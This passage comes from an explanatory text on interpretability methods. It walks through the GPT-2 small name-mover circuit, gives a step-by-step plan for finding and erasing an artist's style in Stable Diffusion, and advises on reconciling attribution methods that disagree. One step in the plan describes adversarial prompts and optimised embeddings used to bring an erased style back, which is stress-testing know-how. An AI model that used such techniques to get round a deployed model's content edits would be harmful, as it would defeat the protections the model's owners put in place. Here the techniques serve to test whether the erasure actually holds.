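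Wang and colleagues instead worked backwards from the output, using a method they call path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes. They first patched the direct route from each head to the logits, leaving out routes through other heads. Three heads had large positive effects (heads 6 and 9 in layer 9, and head 0 in layer 10), and two had large negative effects.

These results show which heads matter, but not what they do. The three positive heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. To test whether these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Together with the patching results, this justifies calling the three heads name movers.

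The next sweep patched the routes into the name movers' queries and found four heads. Patching these four made the name movers attend more to "John". A further sweep found the heads that supply the four with information about the repeated name. If the effects at any stage had been spread over dozens of heads, reporting a broad pattern would have made more sense than tracing further.

Wang and colleagues then tested for redundancy. Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, which led them to the eight backup heads. To find out how much each of these eleven heads contributes, a researcher could test all 2,048 coalitions (subsets of the heads), which would take 409,600 runs for 200 pairs.

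The final circuit had 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced every other head's output with its average, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference (3.10 of 3.56). But a smaller circuit without the backup or negative heads was about as faithful, so this score couldn't show which was more complete. They therefore removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. If the circuit were complete, the two should have behaved alike, but for some sets of heads their logit differences were up to 3.09 apart.

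Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When they inserted an extra sentence about Mary before the clause in which John gives her something, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. The figure was 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, so the added length didn't cause the errors. They admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit.

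The evidence supports the claim that, on sentences from 15 templates, the 26 heads in the circuit reproduce 87% of GPT-2 small's average preference for the right name when the MLPs are left intact. It doesn't support calling these heads the whole mechanism, because the circuit failed the hardest completeness test and the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

### Case 2: an artist's style in an image model

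Suppose a company wants to stop Stable Diffusion 1.5 from imitating Monet. Locating the style and removing it are separate tasks, because an edit can work at a layer that tracing missed and can work poorly at one that tracing correctly identified. Zhang and colleagues organise *Locate, Steer, and Improve* around this distinction. The plan below uses 50 denoising steps with two guidance passes per step, so each picture takes 100 passes.

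1. **Check the measure.** Generate pictures of 20 subjects "in the style of Monet" and "in the style of painting", with the same ten noises for each. That is 400 pictures, or 40,000 passes. A style classifier should separate the two sets, and people should agree with it on a sample. If it can't, find a better measure before altering anything. If people can't separate them either, the model may never have learned the style.

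2. **Search for the layers.** The U-Net has 16 cross-attention layers, which form 15 adjacent pairs. Give one pair at a time the neutral prompt while the other layers keep Monet's name. Five subjects with four noises each make 300 pictures, or 30,000 passes. If no pair removes the style, try three or four layers together. In a diffusion transformer with shared attention, use value-weighted attention to choose the blocks, because there are no separate cross-attention layers to search.

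3. **Confirm the result on the other 15 subjects.** Compare the best pair with two random pairs, using ten new noises. Also try the reverse, giving only the best pair Monet's name and every other layer the neutral prompt. This takes 600 pictures, or 60,000 passes. If the style disappears in the first test but doesn't return in the reverse test, the pair is necessary but other layers contribute too.

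4. **Edit several places.** Change the weights of the chosen layers so that they treat Monet's name like the neutral phrase. For comparison, make the same kind of edit in other cross-attention layers and in the text encoder's first self-attention layer, where Basu and colleagues' edit worked. Keep whichever edit removes the style with the least damage to other painters and to ordinary pictures.

5. **Try to bring the style back.** Use misspellings, titles of Monet's paintings and optimised prompt embeddings. Run the same optimisation for a painter the model never learned, since a long enough search may produce almost any picture. If Monet's style returns much faster than the unknown painter's, the weights still contain it, and the next step is to fine-tune the model against the embeddings that worked.

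The first three steps take 130,000 passes. If they succeed, the company can say that "Monet's name affects the style mainly through these two layers, for these subjects". If the last step also succeeds, it can add that "the edit stops the model from producing the style under the attacks we tried". It cannot say that the two layers store the style, or that the model has forgotten Monet. A company that only needs to remove the style could skip the second and third steps and go straight to comparing edits.

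### When methods disagree

Two methods that give different answers may both be right if they estimate different quantities. For example, a probe may detect a repeated name in a layer where patching has no effect. The first check is therefore whether the methods estimate the same quantity, which requires the same components, contrast input, direction of patching, outcome measure and prompts.

Some mismatches are less obvious:

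- *Direct and total effects.* Kramár and colleagues note that these often disagree when later components compensate for a patch. The heads that detect the repeated "John" work before the final position, so they have no direct effect on the answer at all.
- *Averages with and without signs.* A head that raises the logit difference by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the rest has an average effect of 0, but an average size of 2.
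- *Components and connections.* Zhang and Wang tested GIM, a method designed to find faithful sets of connections. It estimated the effects of single components worse than attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons, which doesn't mean that it does its own job badly.
- *Small and large changes.* In *Towards Unified Attribution*, Zhang and colleagues describe eight methods for crediting input features as simple approximations of the same model. They differ in which nearby inputs they try to fit and how they measure the error, so they can explain one prediction differently.

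If two methods measure different quantities, the researcher should report the results separately, label each with the quantity it measures, and not average the rankings. For example, the average of a head's attention weight and the effect of removing that head doesn't measure anything in particular.

If two methods give different values for the same quantity, at least one estimate is wrong. When one method approximates the other, the exact measurement resolves the disagreement. Zhang and Wang's reliability score can flag doubtful attribution estimates, but at the recommended threshold in Pythia-410M it flagged 40% of components, and only 36% of those had large errors. If the results differ on only five heads, for example, patching those heads is easier than using the score. If two sampled Shapley estimates differ, the researcher can check whether their standard errors could explain the gap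 and, if so, sample more orders.

If neither method approximates the other, the next step is to compare the validation tests each has passed. Results that held up on new prompts, with another metric and against random components deserve more weight than a single high faithfulness score. A method's benchmark record is weaker evidence, especially if the benchmark used a different kind of model.

If both results pass, the researcher should look for an intervention for which the two results imply different outcomes. Suppose one result is that head A passes the repeated name to head B, and the other is that the two heads work in parallel. The researcher can then patch A while holding B at its usual value. The effect of patching A should vanish if A works only through B, and remain if the heads work in parallel. If only part of the effect remains, both routes exist, and the report should give the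 size of each.
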